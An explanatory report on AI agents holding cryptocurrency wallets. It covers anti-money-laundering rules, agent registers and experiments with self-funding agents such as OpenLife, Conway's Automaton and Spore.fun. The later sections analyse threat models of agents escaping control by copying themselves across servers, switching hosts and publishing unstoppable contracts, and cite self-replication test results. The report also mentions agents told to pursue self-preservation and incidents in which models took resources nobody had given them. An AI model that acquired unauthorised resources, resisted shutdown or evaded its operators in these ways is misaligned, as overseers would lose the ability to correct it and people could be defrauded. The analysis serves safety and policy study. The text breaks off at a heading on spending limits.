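In the EU, only a bank or an electronic money company can issue a stablecoin tied to one currency, such as USDC, and both already have anti-money-laundering duties. Issuers of stablecoins tied to several assets don't have these duties directly, but regulators can refuse them a licence if their business carries a serious risk of money laundering.

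Neither regulation deals with AI agents as senders or recipients. The 2027 regulation does cover AI systems that firms use to make decisions about customers, and it requires a person to be meaningfully involved when a firm uses them to accept or refuse a customer. If a bank's software turned down an agent's owner, the owner would therefore have more specific protection than anyone dealing with the agent.

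### International standards

The FATF's recommendations aren't law, but most countries base their own laws on them. The recommendations place duties on intermediaries and generally not on individuals, so they don't cover companies that only make wallet software or hardware. They also don't cover payments between two self-custodial wallets, though sanctions still apply to those payments.

In its March 2026 report, the FATF calls these payments a key vulnerability. Most of its recommendations concern stablecoin issuers, who it says should be able to freeze, withdraw and destroy tokens they have already sold. It also says governments should consider making issuers monitor how people use their tokens in the secondary market, which goes further than the US proposal. It doesn't recommend a ban or an identity check for every wallet.

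Most stablecoin issuers use a deny-list, which lets anyone hold the token except the addresses on the list. With an allow-list, only approved addresses can hold it. A Swiss financial company plans to issue a stablecoin with an allow-list. It will work in self-custodial wallets, but only after a bank or a cryptocurrency firm has verified the wallet's holder. The FATF expects that an allow-list could drive away people who value their privacy.

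An allow-list would limit a token to approved addresses, including those held by agents. A developer could have an agent's address approved in the developer's own name, but an agent with no owner couldn't hold the token.

The FATF's recommendations don't mention AI agents. Its report, much like the US and EU laws, refers to artificial intelligence as something that may improve blockchain analysis tools.

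| Rules | Who bears the duty | What they require for self-custodial wallets | Do they cover AI agents as holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's 2019 guidance | Firms that hold or transmit customers' money | Nothing from people who buy things for themselves | No, but they cover automated money transmission |
| GENIUS Act and the April 2026 proposal | Stablecoin issuers | The issuer must be able to freeze tokens in any wallet | No |
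| US sanctions law | Everyone in the United States | No payments to sanctioned parties | Not specifically, but a person who uses an agent is liable |
| EU transfer-of-funds regulation | Cryptocurrency firms | The firm must assess who controls the wallet above €1,000 | No |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Banks, cryptocurrency firms and other regulated businesses | Cryptocurrency firms must reduce the risks of dealing with the wallet | No |
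| FATF standards | Intermediaries, through national law | Governments should assess and reduce the risks | No |

The absence of special rules matters little when a company runs the agent because, as Wu explains, regulators can hold that company responsible under existing law. Wu considers the question unresolved when an anonymous developer releases an agent that runs on computers in several countries. In that case, a legal duty may exist, but nobody knows whom to enforce it against.

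### Can a register identify agents?

Several companies and researchers want to give agents an identity, under the name "know your agent". In a typical design, a company verifies the agent's owner and issues a signed digital certificate that links the agent to the owner and states what the agent may do, such as spending up to $200 on travel. A seller checks the signature before accepting the agent's order. If something goes wrong, the company can tell the seller or the police who the owner is.

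ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard from August 2025, takes a more open approach. Its contributors included people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It defines three public registers in the form of smart contracts:

- The identity register gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services and how to reach it.
- The reputation register collects ratings from customers.
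- The validation register records the results of checks on an agent's work by other parties.

The identity register doesn't establish who owns an agent, because anyone can make an entry by paying the network fee and no one checks the description. An entry shows only that whoever controls a certain key described the agent in a certain way. This can still help a customer recognise an agent they have used before. But an agent with bad ratings can come back under a new number, and its owner can write favourable reviews from other addresses.

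The main objection to both approaches is that registration is voluntary, so the register would mostly contain the agents that cause the least concern. A company that wants shops to accept its agent will register it. Someone who uses an agent for fraud has no reason to, and an agent that has escaped its owner's control may have nobody to vouch for it.

Supporters can reply that sellers could make registration necessary in practice by refusing agents without a certificate. Web browsers soon got most sites to adopt security certificates by warning users about sites without them. But a handful of browsers reached nearly everyone on the web, while one-cent data comes from many competing sellers, each of which loses a sale whenever it turns an agent away. Large shops, hosting companies and AI providers can more easily insist on a certificate, and many already ask for a named account.

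### Should the duties extend to self-custodial wallets?

Those who want stricter rules point to the scale of the crime. The FATF cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that illegal cryptocurrency transactions reached $154 billion in 2025, with stablecoins making up 84%. The FATF adds that a significant share of illegal stablecoin payments goes through self-custodial wallets. If only exchanges check identity, criminals who can spend stablecoins directly can avoid the checks. The FATF describes such cases, including North Korean entities that used USDT in deals involving military equipment and raw materials such as copper.

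It also acknowledges that there are few reliable figures on how many payments between private wallets are for ordinary purchases. Without them, a government can't tell how many honest people a new duty would burden for each criminal it caught.

The privacy objection is stronger for blockchains than for banks, because banks don't publish their records. Anyone who learns the name behind a blockchain address can see every payment made from it. Thieves could use a register of wallet owners to find people with a lot of money and no bank to protect it. A single agent's payments could also reveal a business's suppliers, prices and current projects.

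Whether identity checks can be enforced depends on the currency. Bitcoin and ether have no company that could enforce them. A law could require people to register their wallets, but someone who ignored it could go on spending. But the issuer of a stablecoin, the kind of money agents use most, could enforce identity checks by switching to an allow-list, as the Swiss plan shows.

It is hard to say whether stablecoin issuers should restrict their tokens to an allow-list of identified users. An allow-list would stop an unidentified agent from using the token before it did any harm, while a deny-list works only after somebody has noticed the harm and found the address. But an allow-list would also exclude people without identity documents, and it would prevent new users from opening a wallet and being paid within minutes, which is much of the reason developers use stablecoins for agents. Some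 users would move to currencies that nobody can freeze, and the police would then have less power over those users than they have now.

Some countries let exchanges send only limited amounts to self-custodial wallets, or require them to verify the owner first. Singapore expects its firms to consider allowing transfers only to a customer's own wallet. In Hong Kong, new token issuers may start with an allow-list, but they must also plan how to control the risks if they later open the token to everyone. Rules for exchanges can slow the flow of money to and from an agent's wallet, but they don't cover payments between two agents that hold their own keys. An allow-list can block those payments, because the token's contract rejects any transfer to or from an address that isn't on the list.

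## Has any agent paid for its own running?

Nobody has documented an AI agent that covered its running costs for months by selling its work. In the most thorough attempt so far, six agents began with $600 each in spring 2026, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. An agent from an earlier experiment, Spore.fun, did better by selling its own cryptocurrency to speculators, and after almost five months its wallet held about $114,000. But the study of that experiment doesn't report the agent's running costs, so it is unclear whether the agent covered them.

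Stories about self-funding agents often count seed money as earnings. The ledger records both as incoming payments. If a developer gives an agent $1,000, the agent can buy its own server, and the developer may then announce that it pays its own way. Without earnings, the agent will stop running when the $1,000 is gone.

### The break-even condition

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper from April 2026, sets out when an agent can be called self-funding. Over some period, such as a week:

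expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference means running the model, and the agent pays for each run. Tools are outside services such as paid data. Failed attempts are a separate term in the sum because the agent also pays for jobs it gets wrong. Revenue is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. An agent with a 10% chance of landing a $200 job in a given week has an expected revenue of $20 for that week.

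The paper identifies running the model as the largest cost and cites the AI company MiniMax, which says its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, 30 days of continuous running costs about $720, before the agent pays for a server or anything else.

The paper's clearest example of income is an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. A week at $1 an hour costs $168, which would leave $32 for the other four items, so on these figures a blogging agent could just about support itself.

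That reading is generous because the $200 comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder and covers a single week, while the $1 an hour is for a different system. The income also came through a platform, not to a wallet. Somebody presumably had to hold an account there, and the platform could close it over the 2,000 automated posts, which would end the income.

An agent that earns more than it spends on average may still run out of money, because its income arrives less steadily than its bills. Suppose an agent spends $24 a day and earns $800 on the last day of each month. It makes a profit of $80 in a 30-day month, but if it starts with $500, it runs out of money on day 21, nine days before its first payment.

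### Why a funded agent still depends on its host

*Self-Sovereign Agent* places an agent that breaks even at only the second of four levels. At the first level, a person pays for everything and can stop the agent by cancelling its accounts. At the second, the agent pays its own bills but still depends on a particular host's machine or account. If the host shuts that machine down, the agent stops, however much money it has.

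An agent at the third level can rent another machine and start a copy of itself there. Copies of the agent will keep running somewhere as long as new ones start faster than hosts and others shut the old ones down. An agent at the fourth level can also change its methods and its own code when, for example, a platform bans it or it loses a source of income.

The third level requires a surplus, because somebody has to fund each copy until it earns money. If the blogging agent really had $32 a week to spare, and no other costs, it would need more than five months to save the $720 needed to run one copy for its first month.

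According to the paper, self-supporting agents are a near-term possibility, although there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. The paper argues that they don't need to be good at everything or run all the time. It would be enough to profit from one narrow trade, or to earn enough in some months to cover the rest. This is a fair point about the $720, which assumes an agent that runs constantly. An agent that runs only for paid work has a much smaller bill, but it also has fewer hours to look for customers.

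### Six agents with $600 each

The strongest test of the break-even condition comes from Japan. In spring 2026, Masumori, Doi and colleagues put six agents on the open internet and gave them no task except to keep themselves running (*OpenLife*, 2026). The agents used OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde, with added software for memory and planning. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a small model hosted locally. Every model call came out of the agent's budget, and an agent with nothing left would stop.

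None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before its $600 ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running on a "basic income" of $15 a day. The agents became less active but kept working, writing and posting.

The agent called sami, the first of the six, kept a public record of its finances. On its fourth day, sami reported that starting up had cost $10.22, at 73 cents for each of 14 sessions. That was half the day's budget. The agent has no memory between sessions, so it had to reread its files at the start of each one.

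The agent then tried most of the obvious ways to earn money online. According to samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the developer site dev.to banned its account after about 30 days of articles, and a Japanese equivalent, Zenn, suspended it. One marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made, and another listed it but never sent work. The agent also submitted four pieces of code for advertised rewards, each against more than 30 competing entries. Every channel had closed within 40 days.

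The $50 came from one early client, who paid for a bot. The $2,370 cost is less reliable, because it equals exactly 79 days at a stated budget of $30 a day and so probably isn't a record of actual spending. The researchers' own figures, $600 followed by $15 a day, would total roughly $1,100 by the same date. With either total, the agent had earned less than 5% of what it cost.

Masumori and colleagues date sami's first independent income a little later. Around day 79, sami collected 20 of its essays into a book, and around day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. The researchers count only income that didn't come from tasks they assigned, which may be why they leave out the $50 job.

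In *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, samiopenlife reports that the agent had sold eleven copies across four volumes by 12 August, for $55 in total. According to the same post, Masumori set up the files, shop page and payment processing for the fourth volume because the agent couldn't. So even this small income depended on a person with an account. At $15 a day, the $55 would pay for less than four days.

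According to the researchers' paper, sami ran out of money like the other agents, and the researchers paid for it to continue. This contradicts a story that spread online, in which five of the six agents ran out of money and shut down while sami survived by freelancing and selling books. Enterprise DNA repeated the story from a thread on X in *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, but warned readers to treat the details carefully.

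#### Why they earned so little

One of the two reasons Masumori and colleagues give is that the internet is built for people. Websites require phone numbers and use puzzles to block programs, so the researchers had to open accounts for the agents. One marketplace that offered work to agents was a scam.

The other reason lies in the agents. The researchers found that a model which competently solves a problem when somebody hands it over is markedly worse at finding the problems whose solution would keep it running. Lack of activity wasn't the obstacle. OpenClaw's standard instructions tell an agent not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and in late April the researchers removed this passage and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then started many more things unprompted, but their income hardly changed. (The researchers made other changes during the run,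 so they can't say how much of the new activity came from the rewording.)

The experiment doesn't show what today's agents could earn. It had no comparison group, the researchers kept changing the software, and all six agents used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Better models should help with the work, but they would help less with a suspended account.

### Conway's Automaton

The best-known attempt to make AI agents pay for their own running or shut down is Automaton, a free program that Sigil Wen released in February 2026. Conway Research's project description, *Automaton*, calls it the first AI that can earn its own existence. When somebody starts an automaton, it generates an Ethereum wallet and uses the wallet's key to sign in to Conway Cloud, which sells servers, domain names and access to AI models for stablecoins and doesn't require a human account.

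The agent's behaviour depends on how much credit it has left. With plenty, it uses a leading model and wakes often. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. At the next stage it does almost nothing except look for income, and at zero it stops. Built-in rules forbid it to harm, deceive or spam people, even to survive.

Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, points out that agents already had wallets, x402 payments and timers to wake them up. Conway combined these, required the agent to earn enough to keep running, and added a shop where it could buy its own computing. Christopher also notes that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver this at any real scale.

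#### Did any automaton cover its costs?

No agent has been documented paying for its own running. Two days after the launch, Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were running, but gave no figures for what any of them had earned. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen explained that agents with a profitable method, such as one for betting on Polymarket, had no reason to reveal it. Traders do keep good methods secret, but an agent could publish its total income and costs without revealing its method, and one credible set of accounts would have been excellent publicity for Conway.

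Wen reported loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and reaching the limit on several personal credit cards. So during those first days, a person was paying at least part of the bill for agents that were supposed to pay for themselves. Wen expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-up companies.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis signed by an agent on Conway Cloud called Fortune Cat, reports that the agent had about $7.61 in credit after more than 230 hours. The agent had also started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped, some because it had given them too little money. The post asks readers for tips and lists four ways of earning that "actually work", but it doesn't give the income from any of them or the agent's starting balance.

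Fortune Cat mostly used MiniMax M2.5, the model estimated to cost $1 an hour. At that rate, $7.61 would last less than eight hours. But the agent had acted only about 160 times in 230 hours, or about once every hour and a half, so its money would last longer.

Another platform, build or die, runs agents on a deposit from the user. Its list of stopped agents, *The Graveyard*, names 66 and gives the number of work cycles each completed. Some ran for hundreds of cycles, and users shut others down early. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

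#### One company behind every automaton

An automaton has its own private key but depends on the company Conway for almost everything else, including its server, model and domain names. Conway also tracks the agent's credit, which determines whether it runs at full speed or stops. If Conway refused an automaton's login, the agent would still have the stablecoins in its wallet but no server to run on, so it couldn't spend them.

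Conway in turn depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for some of the leading models it resells, and any of them could cut it off. Wen also had to buy more physical servers to make room for new automatons.

The program is open source and an automaton can edit its own code, so a developer could adapt it to another host. In principle the agent could too, if it did so before losing access. Its creator also keeps a good deal of control. Conway Research gives creators the right to inspect every change an automaton makes to itself. It also gives them a command for adding money to the automaton's balance, which suggests the designers expected people to top up their agents.

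### Should anyone build agents that have to earn?

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to Conway's launch. Christopher reports that Buterin argued against building agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI", however elegant the mechanism. The loop is the time between an AI acting and a person noticing and correcting the action. Buterin wants Ethereum to supply guardrails for AI, such as limits on what an agent can spend.

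The way these experiments are funded strengthens the objection. A person who has to top up an agent every month has a regular reason to check what it has been doing and decide whether to keep paying. If the agent covers its own costs, that reason disappears, so the better Conway's design works, the longer an agent can run between human reviews.

The developer Nader Dabit defended the project, replying that cryptocurrency has always been about experimentation and that most of the people who moved it forward did so by releasing something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. Wen argues on safety grounds that if people are going to build such agents anyway, it is better to build them in public, where others can watch.

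Dabit makes a good case for running experiments but doesn't answer Buterin's objection to the direction of this one. Wen's argument is more relevant, though publishing a program's code doesn't let anyone watch what thousands of copies are doing. Christopher partly agrees with each and would like to see such agents tested in controlled settings. OpenLife is closer to that than Conway is. Its researchers set the budget, watch the agents and can halt any of them, and they have published results that a sceptic can use.

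### Spore.fun: selling tokens instead of work

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, the company whose enclave software also ran TEE_HEE, launched the Spore.fun experiment on 25 December 2024. Each agent created its own token on pump.fun, promoted it on X and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds, so it didn't have to find customers. If the token's total quoted value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

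Hu and Rong (*Spore in the Wild*, 2025) followed the experiment through blockchain records, interviews with two developers and 17,214 of the original agent's posts. They report that the basic cycle worked. The original agent produced two offspring, Adam and Eve, and later generations had six, four and one. By May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone. The original was still running. Its token was worth $1.1 million at the quoted price, and its wallet held $114,072.

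At $720 a month, $114,072 would pay for about 13 years, which makes the original Spore.fun agent the best candidate for having supported itself. But Hu and Rong don't give its computing bill, the amount its makers put in at the start, or how much of the wallet was in the agent's own token. Any holdings in that token would have sold for less than their quoted value, as with Truth Terminal's. The agent also rented its enclave from Phala, the company that ran the experiment and set the rent.

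The break-even condition counts revenue of any kind, including money from speculators. Speculation is a poor source of steady income, though. People bought the tokens hoping the price would rise, and interest peaked early. Thirteen agents with nearly the same program tried to cover their running costs with this money and failed.

People also did a lot of unpaid work to keep the experiment going, which the agents' costs don't include. Traders known as snipers, many of them automated, watched the parents' wallets and bought up each new token in the block in which it appeared, leaving little for anyone else. The developers first spread each launch over seven tokens and kept the one that snipers had bought least, but ordinary buyers complained. They then had the agent launch candidates in stages, abandon any with suspicious buying and announce the address only afterwards.

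The developers also had a kill switch, and X had something close to one because it can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from those that post through its developer interface. If an agent's income depends on attention, losing its account could cut off that income, even if nobody can reach the key to its wallet.

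### Circle's Steves

In August 2026 Circle published *Meet Steve*, an account of eight agents named after translations of "Steve", under the headline "An AI Agent That Can Pay Its Own Way". It is best read as a company's demonstration of its own products. Circle gave each agent a wallet with some USDC and the task of making as much money as possible by betting on the last three matches of the football World Cup.

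The agents paid per request for match data and other services, and placed their bets on Polymarket without a person approving each one. One took most of its profit while England and Argentina were level at 1–1, and a few declined to bet when they saw no advantage. Most of those that bet aggressively lost money. None exceeded its spending limit, which the agents could not raise.

At the end, the agents had a little over $10,000 between them, which Circle donated to the Apache Software Foundation. Circle doesn't say how much it put in, so it's unclear whether they made a profit. The group gained about 25% if each agent started with $1,000, but lost more than a third if each started with $2,000. Circle also doesn't say what the models cost to run. Even with those figures, three football matches would be too few to separate skill from luck.

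The demonstration shows that agents can spend money quickly and stay within limits. It provides little evidence about whether they can earn it, because Circle supplied the money they spent on data.

| Agents | Money from people | Money the agents brought in | Did it cover their costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLife's six agents | $600 each, then an allowance of $15 a day | For sami, $55 from books by August 2026 and, by its own account, $50 from a job | No |
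| Conway's automatons | Creators' deposits, and server credits that Wen bought | No figures from Wen | No documented case |
| Fortune Cat, on Conway Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown, with $7.61 left |
| Spore.fun's original agent | Not disclosed | Proceeds of its own token | Possibly |
| Circle's eight Steves | A starting balance of undisclosed size | Unknown, with just over $10,000 left | Unknown |

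### Would cheaper models be enough?

Inference keeps getting cheaper, and an agent that earns little would break even if its bill were small enough. Fortune Cat reports that moving from GPT-4 to smaller models saves about 90% on inference. The same saving would cut the $720 a month to $72, and the OpenLife allowance from $15 a day to $1.50. That still wouldn't have been enough for sami, whose costs would have had to fall about fifteenfold because its books brought in just under $1 a day between June and August.

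That is a large fall but a possible one, so an agent with modest sales may well cover a modest bill before long, even if it gets no better at business. However, one banned account would end its independence.

Cheaper inference also lowers what an agent can charge. A customer who would have paid $5 for a piece of research can run the same model for a few cents, and rival agents' costs fall too. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that such competition will push down pay for routine online work. An agent makes a lasting profit only if it has something that customers and rivals can't get by running the same model, such as a reputation, regular clients or data that nobody else has.

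Higher-paid work would help agents cover their running costs much sooner than lowering those costs would. The median freelance job in the Remote Labor Index paid $200, and the best agent now does about 41% of such jobs to a professional standard, or one success in about 2.4 attempts. If an attempt cost $20, each accepted job would cost about $48 and leave $152, enough for ten days of the OpenLife allowance. Three such jobs a month would have kept one of those agents running, but none of the six managed to find three clients a month and an account through which they could pay.

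## How much does a wallet add to what an AI outside human control could do?

A wallet lets an AI agent keep money in an account that no bank can close and spend it without a person's approval, but it doesn't give the agent an income or a computer to run on. It therefore adds little if the operator can still switch the agent off. It would add much more if the agent were already running on a computer its operator couldn't reach, but none of the agents described so far was in that position.

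### The case for concern

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts open routes to harm that an agent with ordinary money wouldn't have. They start from four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government can halt a payment.
- Immutability: nobody can reverse a payment or, in most cases, change a published contract.
- Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses instead of names.
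- Trustless exchange: a contract can pay out automatically, so strangers can deal without trusting each other.

In Marino and Juels's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The example illustrates three arguments, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

#### Autonomy

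1. Nobody can halt a blockchain payment or delete a published contract.
2. An agent may do harm with either one, by mistake, on a criminal's orders or in pursuit of a goal its developers didn't intend.
3. Therefore, some of the harm that agents do will be very hard to stop or undo.

If the operator notices the pyramid scheme and switches off the agent, the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep taking new victims' money.

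#### Anonymity

1. The ledger doesn't show who holds an address, or whether the holder is a person or a program.
2. To stop a harmful agent, somebody has to notice it and find it.
3. Therefore, a harmful agent may go on for longer than it could with a bank account.

Investigators who discover the pyramid scheme may be unable to find the agent behind it. They also can't tell how many similar schemes other agents are running, which makes it hard to decide how strict the safeguards should be.

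#### Automaticity

1. A smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, whoever put up the money.
2. An agent often needs people or companies to do things that it can't do itself.
3. Therefore, an agent can recruit helpers who would otherwise have refused to deal with it, and its contract may go on recruiting after the agent has stopped.

Allen and colleagues give the mild example of a contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. Before acting, the vandal chooses a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon, and registers it with the contract in concealed form. The vandal reveals the detail afterwards to show who did it. The contract can't access news reports itself, so it queries a language model to check whether reports of the vandalism mention a balloon.

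This dependence makes automaticity the weakest of the three arguments. The service that connects the contract to the model can refuse the request if it sees what the contract is for. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could set up a service that never refuses, but the agent would then need that person's help before it could recruit an accomplice.

### How well do the arguments hold up?

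Marino and Juels admit that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges can identify customers when they convert cryptocurrency into bank money, stablecoin issuers can freeze balances, and the public ledger sometimes reveals who owns an address. Some contracts include a way for someone to change or stop them. Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once.

They accept that these gaps make the harms milder, but reply that agents could learn to avoid the controls, for example by dealing with firms that enforce them poorly. This is a good reply for ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it, but a weaker one for stablecoins, because sellers mostly ask for ones that the issuer can freeze.

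A critic could also say that blockchains already made these harms possible and that only the actor is new. Marino and Juels answer that agents can operate at large scale, tend to make mistakes or pursue unintended goals, set themselves intermediate goals such as getting money, and may develop dangerous abilities.

That answer shows that agents could make the harms more common, but not that the harms are new in kind. Marino and Juels themselves cite Forsage, a pyramid scheme that people put on Ethereum in 2020. Its contract is as hard to remove as an agent's would be.

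A more important difference is that the law can deter people. In 2024, a New Zealand court convicted someone over another cryptocurrency pyramid scheme, which could warn others against promoting one. If an AI agent with no owner promoted such a scheme, the court would have nobody to convict.

Some people think the risks of AI error and misalignment are overblown, which would mean the risks of giving AI a wallet are too. Marino and Juels accept that better training may eventually make agents safe. The ROME and OpenAI incidents suggest it hasn't yet, since both models used resources that nobody had given them.

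### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that nobody can stop what an agent does on a blockchain. Companies that sell agent wallets often mean something else by it. Allen and colleagues separate three ideas:

- Automation means that the agent can pay and trade without a person approving each step.
- Intelligence autonomy means that the agent acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules.
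- Execution autonomy means that the agent keeps running even if somebody tries to tamper with it or shut it down.

Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet supplies only automation. It doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and the operator can still shut down the servers. Programs can also automate payments through ordinary financial companies. A blockchain's advantage is that the network treats an agent's payment like anyone else's and is hard to censor.

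An agent's host can switch it off or, less obviously, tamper with its model, the information it receives and the output it sends. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes this tampering and proposes a system of proofs that lets outsiders check where an output came from. The system would expose a dishonest host but wouldn't stop the host from turning off the machine.

Ari Juels co-wrote the position paper and co-edited the survey, and the two disagree less than they seem to. The survey also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which somebody might release deliberately or which might escape from a test environment and copy themselves. Such an agent may have a wallet, but it is hard to stop because it can copy itself.

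Allen and colleagues are right that a wallet doesn't keep an agent running, but their argument doesn't cover the smart contracts an agent publishes. The strongest part of Marino and Juels's case is that these contracts run independently of the agent. An agent that its operator can stop at any moment can therefore publish a contract that the operator can't stop, and it needs only enough ether to pay the network fee.

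The operator's control also depends on their attention, because someone who has lost interest in an agent or doesn't know what it is doing won't shut down its server.

### What can an agent do with a wallet that it couldn't do without one?

Any agent that can run code can generate a key, so a developer can't keep an agent from having a wallet just by leaving out the wallet tools. Marino and Juels conclude that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, meaning one that suggests a model could do great harm. They treat this ability as almost the same as the ability to acquire resources.

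A new wallet is empty, so an agent with a key and no money can do little that it couldn't do before, except receive a payment. Researchers who want to know whether a model is dangerous learn little from watching it create a wallet, and much more from seeing whether the model can get anyone to pay into it.

Once the wallet has money in it, the agent can pay strangers without asking anyone and can publish contracts. If the operator can't read the key, the agent can also keep money that the operator would like back. But a wallet is only one way for an agent to command money, and the others generally buy more:

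| Source of money | What the agent could buy | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Its own self-custodial wallet | Whatever sellers offer for cryptocurrency | The issuer, if the money is in stablecoins, but nobody if it is in ether |
| A willing person | Almost anything that person can buy, including a lease or a bank transfer | The person, their bank or the police |
| A company account | Whatever the company lets the agent buy | The company or its bank |
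| Stolen credentials | Whatever the victim's account allows | The victim or the account provider, once either notices |

A willing person is the most useful of these, because an agent with one human helper can get past every identity check that the helper can pass, without a wallet. Such people are easy to find. Truth Terminal, the OpenLife agents and the first automatons all depended on people who opened accounts, managed money or paid bills for them.

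*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives two reasons why developers might go further and release agents they can't control. An agent that doesn't depend on any one platform may earn more reliably, and some people would release one as an experiment. But a developer who wants the profits has to keep some link to the agent's money, and investigators could follow that link.

Company accounts probably put the most money within agents' reach. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An agent that misused a company's account could do far more financial damage than one spending a few cents at a time from its own wallet. But the company would see the payments on its statement and could close the account the same day.

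A wallet therefore does more to help an agent keep access to money than to increase how much it can spend. It is the only source in the table that can outlast everyone who helped the agent. This matters most when the agent also uses the other sources, because money from a helper or a company is much harder to recover once it is in a wallet whose key only the agent holds.

### Is money or computing the tighter limit?

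How much a wallet adds depends on whether anyone is trying to stop the agent. The six OpenLife agents had hosts who wanted them to keep running, and they ran out of money. If people were trying to shut an agent down, it could stop running even with plenty of money in its wallet.

The two limits also affect each other, since an agent that keeps losing its host must pay to start again each time. Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run and $100 to set up on a new server. If each server lasts 30 days before the host closes the account, set-up adds about $3 a day, bringing the total to about $27. If each server lasts two days, set-up adds $50 a day, bringing the total to $74.

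An agent with $50,000, the amount Truth Terminal received as a gift, could pay $74 a day for almost two years. But it couldn't use the money if its only server shut down before the agent had started another.

A wallet would help an AI pay for computing, but the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that models already find this easier than keeping access to a computer. Its RepliBench test measures the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them.

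A wallet does help an agent avoid one obstacle, identity verification. Allen and colleagues cite research in which models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but couldn't complete the whole process, partly because they struggled with identity checks. A wallet doesn't help an agent pass these checks, but it lets the agent pay hosts that don't require them.

These results are also more than a year old. The success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group METR that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents can now handle tasks about four times as long as they could in autumn 2025, so they may now have less trouble keeping access to a server.

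An agent's model is harder to replace than its server. Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers or those of their business partners. An agent built on one of these can rent a new server, but the company that runs the model can still refuse its requests.

An agent could avoid this by using a model that anyone can download. The institute estimated that the best of these models were four to eight months behind the leading closed models in 2025. An agent that nobody could cut off from its model would therefore probably be slightly less capable than the best agents of its time.

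Access to computing limits an agent outside human control more than money does. The agent can save money for later, but it needs a working machine at all times, and the machine's owner can turn it off.

### Why can't anyone count the wallets that agents control?

There is no public count of the wallets that agents control, and one can't be made from blockchain data alone, because a signature looks the same whether a person or a program made it. Payment patterns aren't conclusive either, as Ling and colleagues found when they tried to separate real purchases from faked ones.

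Public registers aren't much help. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* sorts the entries in the ERC-8004 registers by what the agents offer and whether they do anything:

| Type of entry | Share of registrations |
|---|---|
| Empty placeholders, often unreachable and created in batches | 49.5% |
| Complete entries made from a template, with little activity afterwards | 47.0% |
| Genuine agents with working services | 0.9% |
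| Others, mainly active agents with poor descriptions | 2.6% |

On these figures, a register with 10,000 entries would contain about 90 genuine agents. The registers also omit unregistered agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits them too, and describes in detail only the agents whose files its compilers could retrieve and read.

Agents are also hard for researchers to identify at the websites they visit. Agents can use nearly all the same tools as people and ordinary bots, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), and a simple script can pass as an agent by using an agent's tools.

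Even with perfect data, researchers would have to decide what to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, notes that a single incident can involve dozens of models, running copies, agents and subagents. Copies might also share a wallet or use several each. The meaning of "control" is unclear too. Most people would count Truth Terminal, for example, although a person managed its wallet.

Without a count of wallets outside human control, nobody can say whether they are a growing problem or don't yet exist. Wu argues that sound policy needs independent measurement of how much agent activity there is. Until such measurement exists, a government that limits agents' wallets won't be able to tell whether the limits work.

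### Which safeguards still work if the agent makes its own key?

Most proposed safeguards apply to a particular wallet. They can work well while an agent uses the wallet its developer provided, but the agent can generate a second key that they don't cover.

#### Tests before release

Marino and Juels want developers to test how agents behave with cryptocurrency, including whether they publish scam contracts. They also want developers to test whether agents without wallet tools learn to use a blockchain by themselves. These tests take place before the agent has a key, so it doesn't matter who generates the key later.

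These evaluations show only what a model did in a test. The AI Security Institute uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it can, and tests the steps of self-replication separately. A model that fails the steps probably can't copy itself, but passing them all doesn't mean it could manage the whole process.

The tests are most reassuring when models do badly, and models are doing better. As scores rise, developers have to rely more on evidence about how a model tends to behave. When the institute published its trends report, it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Tests before release also can't cover changes people later make to a downloadable model.

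#### Spending limits

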